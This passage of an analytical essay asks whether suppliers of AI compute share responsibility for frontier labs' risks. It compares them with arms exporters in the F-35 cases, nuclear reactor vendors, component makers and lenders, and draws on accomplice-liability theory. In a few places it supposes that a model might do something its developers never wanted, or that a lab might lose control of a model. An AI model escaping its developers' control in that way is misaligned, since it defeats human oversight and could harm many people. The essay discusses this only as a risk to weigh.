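In September 2024 the British government suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. The Foreign Secretary had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the law of war, and that this created a clear risk of it using British equipment in serious violations. The government exempted F-35 components unless it knew they were going to Israel. Officials generally could not tell which country would receive a part that went into the shared stock. Ministers said that cutting off Israel would disrupt the whole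 F-35 programme, which would weaken NATO and endanger international peace.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, asked the High Court in London to declare the exception unlawful. The judges, Males and Steyn (2025), refused permission for the claim in *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)*, but they did not find that the parts were harmless. As they understood it, the government had decided to stay in the F-35 programme even though some British components would end up in Israel. They described this as a "blunt choice" between accepting the exception and withdrawing from the programme (quoted in GDN Online, *Court rejects NGO’s challenge over F-35 parts to Israel*), and said the choice was "a matter for the executive" (quoted in Tobin, *UK export of F-35 parts to Israel was lawful, court rules*).

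Al-Haq's attempt to appeal failed in November 2025. According to the press summary of the Court of Appeal's *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), two of the three remaining grounds were unarguable because the minister had never claimed to be applying the normal licensing criteria when he made the exception. The criteria themselves allowed ministers to announce special measures for particular cases. GLAN, a legal group that supported the claim, complained in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the judges had declined to rule on how the government assesses Israel's compliance with the law of war.

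The Dutch courts were stricter with their government, though they also left the main judgement to a minister. In 2016 the Netherlands had granted a permanent licence to export F-35 parts, including to Israel. After the war in Gaza began, the trade minister reviewed the licence and let the exports continue. Oxfam Novib and two other organisations sued. In February 2024 The Hague Court of Appeal found a clear risk that Israel might use its F-35s in serious violations of the law of war, and ordered the exports to stop.

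On 3 October 2025 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) held that the minister, not the appeal judges, should have assessed the risk, and gave the minister six weeks to reassess it. It also held that the minister had used the wrong test the first time. A minister has no duty to reopen a licence when circumstances change, but one who does must apply the criteria in the Arms Trade Treaty and the EU's rules, and may not let the exports continue after finding a clear risk. The Dutch minister therefore had less freedom than the British one, who had accepted that there was a clear risk but made an exception.

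The Dutch government then kept Israel excluded from its general licence for F-35 parts. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, it said that one month was too short a time to judge whether the ceasefire in Gaza would last, and promised another review within six months. Dutch firms could still send parts to other countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Netherlands puts sale of F-35 parts to Israel on hold*.

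Both countries required licences for the components, and Britain made its exception because of the programme's value to Britain's allies, so neither case depended on whether a part is a weapon. A compute supplier therefore can't escape an arms supplier's duties just by pointing out that it sells an input. The cases are less useful against Huang's argument that compute is an input to almost everything, because an F-35's tail section is designed for one warplane and can't be used to discover drugs.

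Arms-control officials deal with general-use goods mainly by looking at the customer. Under the EU's treatment of dual-use goods, for example, the same item may need closer scrutiny when an army is buying it. A similar approach to compute would ignore a student renting one chip and look closely at a lab reserving a hundred thousand for several months, whose purpose is much easier to guess. Huang's objection about electricity is much weaker for customers of that size. A power company can't sensibly be held responsible for everything its customers do, but one that built a power station solely to supply a dangerous project could reasonably be asked to justify that decision. Compute's many uses are a strong reason not to treat every chip as a weapon, but they do little to justify a supplier ignoring what its largest customers are doing.

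The shared stock of F-35 spares also resembles chip sales more than cloud computing. A manufacturer that sells chips through server companies may not know where each one ends up. A cloud provider's customers share machines too, but the provider can cut off one customer without disconnecting the rest, so it would find it much harder than the British government did to argue that it had to supply everybody or nobody.

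### Would the buyer get the compute anyway?

Huang's other claim, that China can make its own chips, is a version of an excuse Christensen calls the inconsequence argument, in which a seller says a sale is permissible because someone else would have made a similar one, leaving the victims no worse off. In 2014, after the Hong Kong police used British tear gas on protesters, the British foreign secretary Philip Hammond said they could have bought it from the United States. This excuse doesn't fit the clear-risk test that the Dutch Supreme Court told the minister to apply to F-35 parts, because that test concerns what the buyer might do with the goods, regardless of who else would sell them.

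A seller can argue in two ways that its sale makes no difference. It can say afterwards that the sale turned out to make none, but if its evidence beforehand suggested otherwise, it was merely lucky. Or it can say that the evidence available before the sale shows that the sale is unlikely to matter. This second argument is more defensible, but Christensen thinks that sellers will often find it very hard to establish. Other suppliers may be unable to offer the same goods in the same quantity, at the same price and at the same time, and their governments may refuse them a licence.

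Another seller can push prices down, so the buyer gets more for its money. Christensen imagines Britain offering Bahrain weapons for less than the United States does. Even if Bahrain would have bought the same weapons from the Americans, the British offer leaves it with money to spend on more weapons or on something else. Nvidia can have a similar effect without cutting its prices. Huang told Patel that when American labs can't afford enough of its chips, "we even invest in them". A supplier that helps pay for its customer's purchases can hardly say that the customer would have bought as much without it.

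Patel pressed Huang hardest on whether the quality of Nvidia's chips matters. Huang had said that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were better, and also that Chinese labs would do the same work without them. Patel asked how both could be true. Huang replied that people take what they can get when they have no better choice, which explains why they would buy from Huawei but not why the result would be the same. He then said that Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program. On that view, the sale has much more effect on whether developers learn to use Nvidia's software or Huawei's than on what they can build. This position is coherent, but Huang immediately added that Nvidia would of course be sending China compute as well. Chinese companies also spent billions of dollars on licensed Nvidia chips in 2026, presumably because they thought the extra performance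 or convenience was worth the money.

The argument from quality is weaker for American labs, because they have other good chips available. As Patel noted, Anthropic and Google had trained Claude and Gemini, arguably two of the three best models at the time, on Google's own chips. If Nvidia alone refused to supply Anthropic, the lab would be inconvenienced and perhaps delayed, but it would not have to stop.

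A shortage makes it harder to argue that refusing a sale changes nothing because the buyer would go elsewhere. Huang agreed that demand for AI hardware exceeded supply. Patel quoted an industry estimate that AI chips would take up 60 percent of one of TSMC's most advanced production processes in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Google's chips, like Nvidia's, come largely from TSMC. When every good supplier has sold out, a lab that loses a large order can replace it quickly only by outbidding someone else. Even a few months' delay could matter if, as in Patel's example, others use the time to repair their software. Huang expects none of these bottlenecks to last more than two or three years, so the argument may become more convincing as factories expand.

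But the shortage also gives the supplier a better version of the argument. If Nvidia refuses one lab, it will sell the same chips to the next customer, which may well be another frontier lab. The refusal changes who has the compute without reducing the total. That matters if the first lab is unusually careless, but much less if the danger comes from several labs racing to build the same thing, since the second lab will probably do much what the first would have done. The argument is stronger for a single cloud provider than for Nvidia, and weaker for TSMC, because hardly anyone can replace TSMC.

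So the inconsequence argument is sometimes true of a particular sale. It doesn't follow that the sale is permissible. Christensen discusses a case in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a bystander some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, but it still seems wrong to accept. Christensen also points out where the comparison with arms exporters breaks down. The bystander must intend to kill the villager to get the jellybeans, whereas many exporters only foresee that a buyer may misuse the weapons. A compute supplier is further still from the bystander, since it may reasonably hope that its customer will harm nobody. (Christensen's main reply is different: a sale can also wrong victims by the contempt it appears to express.)

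The International Court of Justice rejected a related excuse in 2007, in a case about states' duty to prevent genocide. It said that a state that fails to use the means available to it cannot defend itself by proving that they would not have been enough, partly because several states, each doing its duty, might together have prevented what none could prevent alone. Males and Steyn quote the passage in their F-35 judgment. The ruling binds states and concerns genocide, so it creates no duty for chip companies. But its reasoning fits a market with few suppliers, where one refusal might only move a lab's order to a competitor, while refusals by Nvidia, Google and TSMC together would leave the lab with almost no other suppliers.

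## The case for comparing compute suppliers with other sellers of dangerous inputs

Christensen's soldier with the jellybeans wants somebody dead, and the regimes that worry arms-control officials want to use force on people. A frontier lab wants a product that works. If its project ended in disaster, it would most likely be because the lab had misjudged something. So someone could agree that compute is more than an ordinary input and still think supporters of the arms comparison have picked the wrong seller. A closer comparison would be a seller who supplies a lawful customer whose project might go badly wrong.

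The obvious comparisons for compute suppliers are with companies that export nuclear reactors, companies that make parts for other firms' machines, and people who lend equipment to careless users. Nobody wrote the rules for these other suppliers with AI in mind, so applying them to compute takes some inference.

### What reactor vendors check before a sale

In September 2011, six months after the Fukushima accident, the companies that export nuclear power plants announced a common code of conduct. They had begun drafting it about three years earlier, in talks run by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Carnegie's announcement, *World's leading nuclear power companies adopt principles of conduct* (2011), lists nine companies from Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. According to World Nuclear News' *Reactor vendors sign up to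 code*, these were all the reactor exporters then in business.

The version of the code that took effect in January 2015 is titled *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct*. Before signing a contract, a vendor makes "a reasonable judgment" that the buyer's country has, or is developing, the laws, regulator and organisations that a safe nuclear programme needs. The country should also have enough industry, including a reliable power grid, to support the plant for decades, or a credible plan to build it before the plant starts up. The vendor does not have to do all the investigating, because the country provides the information, either from its own assessment or from an outside review, such as one by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The vendor also judges whether the public would receive adequate and prompt compensation after an accident.

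Vendors promise less once the plant is running, because they accept that the operator then has the main responsibility. They help identify safety improvements and build the essential ones into plants they sell later, but they change the existing plant only if the operator asks and the two sides agree on terms. Their commitment on weapons is stricter: they promise to inform their own government if they have serious concerns that their equipment is contributing to the spread of nuclear weapons.

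The code is voluntary and creates no legal duty. The companies mention a selfish reason for adopting it in the preamble, which is that people may treat a harmful event at one plant as a harmful event everywhere, and this would limit the contribution of nuclear energy. After an accident at a badly run plant, every vendor could lose its orders, including vendors that had refused to supply that plant.

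Compute suppliers could adopt a version of this. Before agreeing to supply a lab with a hundred thousand chips, a cloud provider would form a reasonable judgment about whether the lab tests its models for dangerous abilities, can prevent their theft, and has someone with the authority to halt a training run. The provider could rely on an outside evaluator's report instead of examining the models itself. Compute suppliers also share the reactor vendors' selfish reason for doing this, since a serious accident at one lab could lead governments to restrict all of them.

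The comparison is weaker on what the seller knows. A reactor vendor designed the reactor, so it often understands better than the buyer how the plant could fail. Under the *Principles of Conduct*, it exports only technology that operating experience, or a programme of tests or analysis, has shown to be reliable. India has drafted a stricter rule for imports, under which the government would license a foreign reactor design only if the regulator in its country of origin had approved it and a reactor of that design was already operating somewhere, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). A standard chip would easily pass such a test, but the untried part of an AI project is the model, which the lab designs and may not have finished when it orders the compute.

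Reactor vendors can also judge a customer against the IAEA's safety standards, while no standards for frontier AI are as detailed or as widely accepted. The code is mostly about countries, which makes sense for exports, but several frontier labs are in the United States, so a check on the country would not distinguish between them. A compute supplier would have to judge the individual lab, with less outside help.

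### Why nuclear liability falls on the operator

If a reactor fails, the vendor usually pays nothing. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, one of the main treaties on nuclear accidents, only the plant's operator is liable to the victims. Lawyers call this *channelling*. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary on the treaty, explains that the operator is liable even if it did nothing wrong, and must carry insurance or other financial security to cover the claims. It also explains that victims may not sue the supplier of a faulty part, although they might well have a case under ordinary law.

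The operator normally cannot recover the money from the supplier either, unless their contract expressly gives it that right. The only other exception is that the operator may pursue an individual who caused the damage on purpose, though not that individual's employer.

According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, operators are in the best position to keep their plants safe. Many firms contribute to a nuclear plant, so victims would have great difficulty proving which was legally responsible. Insurers can also cover only a limited amount of nuclear risk. If every supplier had to insure against the same accident, the total cost of insurance would rise and victims would be no better off.

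Suppliers' governments had commercial reasons as well. Nuclear Engineering International (2015) quotes a 2001 letter in which the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, asked the president to seek approval of another treaty that channels liability to operators. Powell complained that American suppliers faced potentially unlimited liability in their foreign business. US domestic law works slightly differently. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brief Historical Context* explains that an American supplier may in principle be liable, but that the operator bears the cost, and a fund to which the nuclear industry contributes pays what insurance does not cover.

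Channelling is therefore a bargain, not a judgement that suppliers are never to blame. The supplier escapes liability because the operator accepts liability without fault and insures against it. No treaty puts frontier labs in the operator's position, so a compute supplier that wants a reactor vendor's immunity should presumably want its largest customers to be liable without fault and insured.

India's 2010 liability law still required the operator to compensate victims regardless of fault, but the operator could then recover money from the supplier on three grounds, listed in PRS Legislative Research's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*. Two of them, an agreement in the contract and intentional damage, resemble the exceptions in the Paris Convention. India added a third for accidents resulting from defective equipment or materials.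 This clause had wide political support. The BJP, then in opposition and now the governing party, joined the Left in resisting attempts to weaken it, according to South First's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers*.

The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *SHANTI Act*, calls foreign suppliers' open-ended liability under India's 2010 nuclear liability law a key factor in their reluctance to enter the Indian market. In December 2025 India replaced that law with the SHANTI Act, which leaves out defective equipment as a ground for recovering money from a supplier. Sharma (2026), in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, points out that an operator can still negotiate a right to recover money in its contract with the supplier.

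The change remains controversial. Rathore (2026) argues in *Shared Liability* that the old clause gave suppliers an important incentive to make their equipment safe. A group of retired civil servants and scientists has challenged the new Act in India's Supreme Court, partly because it exempts suppliers. At a hearing in August 2026, the chief justice said that the Act's limits on compensation would not stop a constitutional court from awarding more (Roy, *Courts can override liability caps under SHANTI Act for nuclear accidents*). A rule that only the operator pays is no use to victims if the operator pays too little. The highest limit in the Act is 30 billion rupees, for the largest reactors, and Sharma expects it to be grossly inadequate after a serious accident. A frontier lab that caused a catastrophe would very probably be unable to pay for it either.

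India's experience is better evidence that liability discourages sales than that it makes equipment safer. Even the effect on sales is hard to measure, because nuclear power had other problems. CSIS's *Back in Play* welcomes the new openings for American companies but notes that renewable energy with storage is cheaper than new nuclear plants in most cases. Someone who thinks frontier AI is advancing too fast might regard fewer sales as a benefit, but India's clause mainly covered faulty goods and poor services, so a similar clause for AI would do little to a company whose chips worked perfectly.

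### Makers of component parts

Most firms that supply parts for dangerous machines have no treaty to protect them. In the United States they rely on the *component-parts doctrine*, which a factory accident in Memphis illustrates.

In 1996 McArthur Davis, who worked at a plant making microwave ovens, reached into a metal press to remove a piece of scrap. A colleague restarted the production line, and the press crushed Davis's hand. The press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the machine if anything interrupts it. But the factory had to switch the curtain off to run the line, because a robot stood in the path of the beam. Komatsu had made the press, and another company, Orii, had drawn the layout of the line to the factory owner's specifications.

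Davis sued both companies and settled with Orii. A federal appeals court then asked Tennessee's highest court when the maker of a sound component is liable for a dangerous whole. The answer, in the Supreme Court of Tennessee's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), adopts section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American case law. The seller of a component is liable if the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. If the component is sound, the seller is liable only when all of these are true:

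- the seller substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product;
- the integration made the product defective;
- that defect caused the harm.

The judges did not decide whether Komatsu was liable, though a lower court had ruled in its favour. California has the same rule, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*. Fischer (2002) observed that the cases applying it often appear confused and contradictory.

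The rule exists mainly so that suppliers do not have to become experts in every customer's business. Without the rule, component makers would have to hire engineers to check machines they did not help design. The Supreme Court of Tennessee discusses an earlier case in which a company sold a furnace to a foundry. The company knew how the foundry planned to install the furnace but did not design the installation, which left an open pit that a worker fell into. The company was not liable, because the furnace was not defective and the foundry had created the pit. A component maker is therefore not liable for harm merely because it knew about a customer's plans.

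This reasoning fits most sales of compute, because a cloud provider with a million customers cannot study what each of them is building. The reasoning is much less convincing for sales to a few labs that each spend billions of dollars, and some suppliers, such as Google, already employ people who understand the labs' work.

**Custom chips and joint clusters.** Whether a compute supplier "substantially participates" in a lab's product depends on who does the design work. According to the *Restatement*'s comments, a supplier may be participating if it designs a component specifically to work as part of the customer's product, helps modify the product to accept the component, or plays a substantial role in choosing the component. A supplier that only designs a part to the buyer's specifications or gives technical advice about it is not participating.

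A cloud provider that rents out standard servers is clearly not participating, and neither is a factory that makes a chip from a lab's finished drawings, however unusual the chip. But suppose a chip company's engineers spend two years with a lab's engineers, shaping a chip around the lab's next model and suggesting changes to the model so that it runs well on the chip. That looks very much like substantial participation. A supplier could also be participating substantially when it helps design a cluster, in which thousands of chips work together as one machine, if it did much of the work of deciding which chips and network the lab needed.

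Besides the supplier's participation, the doctrine requires that the integration make the product defective, and this requirement fits AI badly. A cluster that trains a model does not become part of the model, just as Komatsu's presses did not become part of the microwave ovens. If one of those ovens had caught fire, the missing light curtain in Memphis would not have been the cause. A supplier that helped to design a training cluster might well be liable for a fault in the cluster, such as an emergency shutdown that failed, but it would be much harder to hold the supplier liable for a model that the lab had trained to do something dangerous.

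The connection is closer when the lab runs the model for its customers, because the chips and the model then form a single system. Even so, a custom chip mainly makes the model faster or cheaper to run. A court would also have to decide whether a model counts as a product, and whether it is defective if it does what its developer intended, such as finding software flaws, but for the wrong person.

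Joint design would therefore rarely make a supplier legally liable for a model's behaviour, but it may matter more morally. Component makers have a good excuse for not investigating a product if they would have to start from nothing. A company that has designed hardware around a lab's next model cannot use that excuse about anything its engineers learned while doing the work.

### Lending to a careless user

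Under the component-parts doctrine, a supplier of non-defective equipment faces little risk of liability for what a reckless customer does with it. *Negligent entrustment* can make the supplier liable in some of these cases. In the usual example, someone who lends a car in good condition to a person they know to be a dangerous driver may have to compensate anyone the driver injures.

Section 390 of an older summary of American law, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, puts this more generally. It applies to anyone who supplies a movable thing to a person who they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. The likelihood must come from the user's "youth, inexperience, or otherwise". Nobody has to intend any harm, and the lender's fault is their own carelessness in handing over the keys. (Whether the lender also shares moral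 responsibility for the driver's recklessness is a separate question.)

This fits a frontier lab better than the arms trade does, because the customer may be well-meaning. It also covers both kinds of compute supplier. Section 390 would suit a company that sells chips outright, and Section 308 of the same *Restatement* applies to someone who lets another person use a thing while keeping control of it, as a cloud provider does.

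A frontier lab, however, usually understands the danger better than its supplier does, because it employs many of the people who know most about how its models could fail. In the standard case, the supplier is the better judge, as when a parent can see that a teenager is not ready to drive on a motorway even if the teenager cannot. If a lab says that a training run is reasonably safe, a cloud provider's sales department is in a poor position to contradict it.

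An expert customer can still be reckless, however. In *Martell v Driscoll et al*, a Kansas court included drivers with "known habits of recklessness" among those who cannot drive with ordinary care. A racing driver may know far more about cars than the friend who lends one, but the friend can still know that the driver has crashed three times while drunk. Similarly, a compute supplier could judge a lab reckless without understanding its models if it knew that the lab had repeatedly skipped promised tests or hidden accidents from the authorities. It can learn such facts from outside evaluators, regulators or the lab's former employees.

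A lab that openly calls its own work dangerous and carries on is harder to judge. Another Kansas case, *Tran v Nguyen*, raised a similar question. Tran said that the people who lent Nguyen a van had negligently entrusted it to him. The van had a frayed seat belt, a loose spare tire and a missing middle seat, and Tran argued that Nguyen was a careless driver because he drove it when he knew, or should have known, that it was unsafe. The lenders replied that there was no evidence that Nguyen was incompetent or careless, and the trial court ruled in their favour. A lab's warnings about AI would probably be weak evidence of recklessness too, because a careful lab might give the same warnings as a careless one, and might give them more often.

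Negligent entrustment also presupposes that some people can do the activity safely. It distinguishes dangerous drivers from the many ordinary ones. Some critics of frontier labs believe that nobody yet knows how to build very powerful AI safely, so even the most careful lab is taking an unreasonable risk. If they are right, the danger comes from the activity itself and has little to do with any particular customer's habits. A supplier could try to rely on the words "or otherwise", but that would stretch a rule about dangerous users to cover an activity that nobody should be doing.

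### The duties of a supplier with a lawful customer

These rules differ on who should pay after an accident. A reactor vendor normally pays nothing, even if its part was faulty. A component maker pays if its part was faulty. Someone who lent a car to a known drunk may have to pay even if nothing was wrong with the car. So neither a compute supplier nor its critics can settle the question of liability by appealing to how other dangerous industries work.

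The component-parts doctrine and the rule against negligent lending are easier to reconcile on how a supplier should behave before the sale. A supplier should provide sound equipment and refuse a customer it knows to be reckless, and it takes on more responsibility if it helps design the system that uses the equipment. The component-parts doctrine does not itself require the refusal, but it does not protect a negligent lender either, because American courts apply both rules.

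The main disagreement is over whether a supplier must look for evidence. Reactor vendors have said that they will. Under the component-parts doctrine, suppliers have no general duty to inspect a customer's designs, and negligent entrustment depends on what the supplier already knows or has reason to know. For the largest orders of compute, the reactor vendors' approach seems the most sensible. The main objection to inspection is its cost, which is small compared with the value of such contracts. A review of a lab's safety arrangements would go further than a know-your-customer check that only establishes who the customer is.

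A supplier following these rules would begin by trusting a competent lab, and would stop supplying it when there was good evidence against that lab in particular. It would not have the arms exporter's duty to refuse a sale because of what a buyer *might* do, and it would not have to refuse every lab on the grounds that the whole field is dangerous. Nuclear regulation deals with that kind of worry by licensing the operator. Under the draft rules described by World Nuclear News, an Indian company would need a licence to build, own, operate and decommission a reactor. A vendor could negotiate with a company that had only preliminary approval, but the company could not build the plant until it had a government licence.

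## Whether a supplier shares in a harm that its buyer does not intend

Someone who lends a car to a known drunk may have to compensate the people the drunk injures. Whether the lender is also an accomplice to the drunk driving is a separate question. That question matters more for the comparison with arms dealers, because Christensen objects that arming oppressive regimes makes the seller complicit in their crimes.

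Those crimes are intentional, as when a police force shoots peaceful protesters. But a frontier lab might cause a disaster unintentionally, because a model did something nobody at the lab wanted or because the lab lost control of the model.

An arms company and a compute supplier both mainly want to be paid, so their intentions differ much less than their buyers' do. The objection therefore has to be that the buyer's state of mind affects the seller's responsibility, and it isn't obvious why it should.

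### Why an accomplice usually has to intend the crime

Criminal courts in England and America generally require an accomplice to have intentionally helped or encouraged the principal (the person who commits the crime). Some American courts will convict a helper who merely knew what the principal was going to do, but most require that the helper intended the crime to happen. *Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) describes a Californian called Beeman who told two burglars about the layout of his sister-in-law's home. The state's supreme court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that knowing the burglars' plan was enough to make him an accomplice.

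Kadish finds this puzzling. A driver who kills someone through recklessness can be guilty of manslaughter without intending any harm, so why is recklessness not enough when the harm comes through another person? He identifies three considerations behind the rule.

One argument is that an accomplice's guilt should match the crime. Suppose an employee, ill in bed, needs some records from his employer's safe and gives the combination to a man he knows to be a career burglar. He realises there is a substantial risk that the man will come back to steal, but thinks the records are worth it. The burglar later empties the safe. The employee took a serious risk with his employer's money, but he never intended to steal, which burglary requires, so his guilt does not match the burglar's.

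Another consideration is the security of ordinary business. If people could become criminals because of what their customers might do, they would have to worry about many harmless transactions. The last consideration is an ethic of individualism, under which each adult answers for their own conduct and shares in someone else's crime only by choosing to help.

The example of the safe seems to excuse compute suppliers, but it would also excuse many arms dealers. An exporter who knows that an army may shell civilians, and hopes that it won't, is in much the same position as the employee.

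### When the buyer's own wrong is recklessness

In Kadish's example of the safe, the employee's guilt does not match the crime because burglary has to be intentional. But Kadish adds that some crimes can be committed recklessly, and an accomplice's recklessness may be enough to match those. Kadish takes the definition of recklessness from the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of criminal law. It means consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.

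Suppose a father gives his car keys to his son, a bad learner driver who is known to take wild risks. The son goes for a joyride and kills someone. Neither of them wanted this. Kadish thinks the father still has the guilt needed for manslaughter, which is a crime of recklessness. The British lawyer Glanville Williams had objected that the father was reckless in looking after his keys, whereas the son was reckless in driving. Kadish replies that accomplices never do quite what the principal does. A person who hands over a weapon, for example, does not strike the blow. The father may well deserve a lighter sentence than the son, but that is a difference of degree.

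Kadish was writing about neither trade, but on his reasoning, the buyer's lack of bad intentions makes it easier to treat the supplier as an accomplice, provided that the buyer really is reckless. Torture, like burglary, has to be intentional, so an arms seller who merely risked it would not have the torturer's kind of guilt, though if the victims died, the seller's guilt might match manslaughter. A lab that recklessly trained a dangerous model would be like the son, and a supplier that knew the danger and disregarded it would be like the father.

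Kadish also thinks lawyers exaggerate the threat to ordinary business. A taxi driver who vaguely suspects a passenger of being a criminal has not disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The law could also cover only serious crimes and exempt trivial help, such as showing an arsonist how to fasten a seat belt. A contract for a large part of a frontier lab's compute would clearly not be trivial help.

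That leaves individualism, which Kadish believes is the real reason for the rule. The father can be compared with a motorist who drives over a mountain in winter on bald tyres and kills a hitchhiker. The death also required rain, a sudden frost and a hitchhiker in the wrong place, but people don't think the motorist is less to blame because of them. When the intervening event is another person's decision, people feel that the blame is smaller, even if the harm was equally likely. Kadish doesn't find this feeling rationally convincing and speculates that it is a product of evolution, but accepts that the law cannot stray too far from what most people feel.

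Kadish does not recommend changing the law, because America already overuses criminal punishment. At most, Kadish would prefer narrow statutes for compelling cases such as child abuse. English law has since moved further from punishing accomplices for recklessness. For about thirty years, English courts could convict someone who joined in one crime of a further crime that they merely foresaw their partner might commit. The UK Supreme Court ended this in *Jogee* (2016), and an accomplice must now intentionally assist or encourage the crime. A compute supplier is therefore very unlikely to face prosecution as a lab's accomplice. Kadish's argument is still useful for judging moral responsibility, where the overuse of prisons is irrelevant.

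Rogers (1998), in *Accomplice Liability for Unintentional Crimes*, would draw the line differently. In one example, a passenger late for an appointment demands that the driver speed, and the driver, unable to stop in time, hits another car and kills its driver. Rogers counts the passenger as an accomplice because the passenger intended the speeding, which made the driving dangerous. Rogers is more doubtful about a car owner who gives the keys to a drunk. The owner may have meant to help the drunk drive, but is unlikely to have meant the drunk to fall asleep at the wheel.

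Whether a compute supplier is more like the passenger or the owner depends on what is wrong with the lab's conduct. If training such a powerful model is itself an unreasonable risk, the supplier meant to help with the dangerous act, because it sold the compute for the training run. If the training would have been acceptable but the lab skipped its safety tests, the supplier never meant to help the lab skip them. So on Rogers' test, people who think nobody should be building these models have a better case for calling the suppliers accomplices than people who only object to careless labs.

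### Enabling, shopkeeping and causing

A later development of Kadish's argument limits reckless complicity to *enabling* a wrong, which roughly means making it possible rather than encouraging it. This version would fit compute suppliers well, because no lab can train a frontier model without chips, though nobody supposes that Nvidia encourages labs to be careless.

Hurd and Moore (2016), in *Untying the Gordian Knot of Mens Rea Requirements for Accomplices*, would also relax the requirement of intention, so that an accomplice would need only the state of mind that the crime itself requires. They accept that this would catch too many people, so they would add a separate defence, the "shopkeeper's privilege", for those who supply goods and services in the ordinary way. Open Casebook's *People v. Lauria* introduces such a case, in which a vendor of ordinary goods or services learns that customers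 are using them for crime. It also gives the example of gun sellers who suspect some of their buyers.

Hurd and Moore's tentative explanation, which they call sketchy, is that people should look after their own moral conduct and that other people's failings should not reduce their freedom to do so. They also cite the criminal law theorist George Fletcher, who suggests that a supplier continuing its regular practice of selling is more like someone who fails to prevent a crime than someone who helps with it. A cloud provider renting standard servers at its usual prices could reasonably claim such a privilege. A supplier that built a data centre for one lab and also invested in that lab seems to have a much weaker claim, because it had no regular practice to continue.

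The legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that principals and accomplices both make a difference to what happens, but accomplices make theirs through the principal. Someone who pays a hitman causes the hitman to kill, though the hitman remains the killer. Likewise, a lab's free decision to train a model does not stop the compute supplier from having contributed to it. But Gardner's accomplice contributes to somebody else's *wrong*, so if the lab does nothing wrong and the harm is an accident, the supplier is not an accomplice on his account.

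### Scoring an arms sale and a compute contract

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarises a way of measuring these things, from Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They treat an accomplice's blame as the product of several factors, plus a further amount for sharing the wrongdoer's purpose:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

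*Responsibility* depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew that it was contributing, and knew that the principal's act was wrong. *Badness* is how wrong the principal's act is. *Contribution* covers how essential the help was, how close it was to the harm, whether the accomplice could take it back, and what part the accomplice played in the planning. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal but has zero responsibility, and so no blame.

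The table applies the factors to a company selling rifles to a police force known to torture prisoners and to a cloud provider renting chips to a frontier lab for its next training run.

| Factor | Rifles for the police force | Compute for the lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | High. The company sells freely and has read the reports of torture. | Uncertain. The provider sells freely and knows what the chips are for, but may not know whether the lab is doing anything wrong. |
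| Badness | High, and well documented. | Anything from zero to extreme, depending on whether the lab's risk-taking is justified. |
| Contribution | Moderate. Officers may use the rifles directly on victims and the company cannot recall them, but the force could buy others. | Large for the training run, but further from any eventual harm. The provider can cut the lab off. |
| Shared purpose | Usually none. | None in a disaster. Some in the training run, particularly if the provider has invested in the lab. |

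The buyer's intentions make little difference to the score for shared purpose. The arms company doesn't want anyone tortured, so it scores about zero, as does the supplier of computing power. The two trades do differ in badness. They also differ in responsibility, because a supplier can't know that a lab is acting wrongly if the lab isn't.

Some invented numbers show how much the cloud provider's blame depends on how bad the lab's conduct is. If the arms company scores 0.9 for responsibility, 0.9 for badness and 0.4 for contribution, multiplying the three gives it a blame of 0.324. If the provider scores 0.6 for responsibility and 0.6 for contribution, and the lab's conduct scores 0.9 for badness, the provider's blame is also 0.324. It falls to 0.036 if the lab's conduct scores 0.1, and to zero if the lab is doing nothing wrong. Nobody can measure these quantities to one decimal place, but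 multiplying them captures Gardner's point that an accomplice needs a wrong to contribute to.

Badness can probably be high even when the harm is unintended. In an example from Kadish, the coach of a pistol team holds practice beside a footpath, and a student accidentally shoots a passer-by. Another coach chooses a safe place, knowing that one of the students has threatened to kill a man who often visits it, and that student shoots the man. If the two risks were equally large and equally unjustified, someone who judges actions by their consequences will blame the coaches equally. Others will say it is worse to risk a murder, because murder is worse than accidental killing. But even on that view, the number of potential victims matters a lot, and an unjustified gamble with millions of lives would presumably be worse than most intentional crimes.

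### The case that the lab's risk-taking is not wrong

Recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, and people take justifiable ones all the time. Surgeons perform operations that some patients do not survive, and airlines fly planes that occasionally crash. Calling a project very dangerous doesn't show that it is wrong to go ahead.

A defender of the labs could argue that advanced AI might cure diseases that kill millions of people each year, so delaying it could also lead to deaths. The defender could add that labs take precautions, and that some dangers can be discovered only by building and testing a model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point, that developers test models before release because they do not yet know what the models can do.

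A lab might also argue that if it stopped building models, less careful rivals would take the lead. This sounds like the arms dealer's excuse that somebody else would make the sale. Gardner thinks the excuse usually fails because dealers can appeal to other people's sales only if they sell in order to prevent those sales, and they rarely do. A lab that builds models in order to keep careless rivals from taking the lead has the right kind of reason, although it must also be right that its work has this effect. A supplier that sells to careful and careless labs alike cannot use the same defence.

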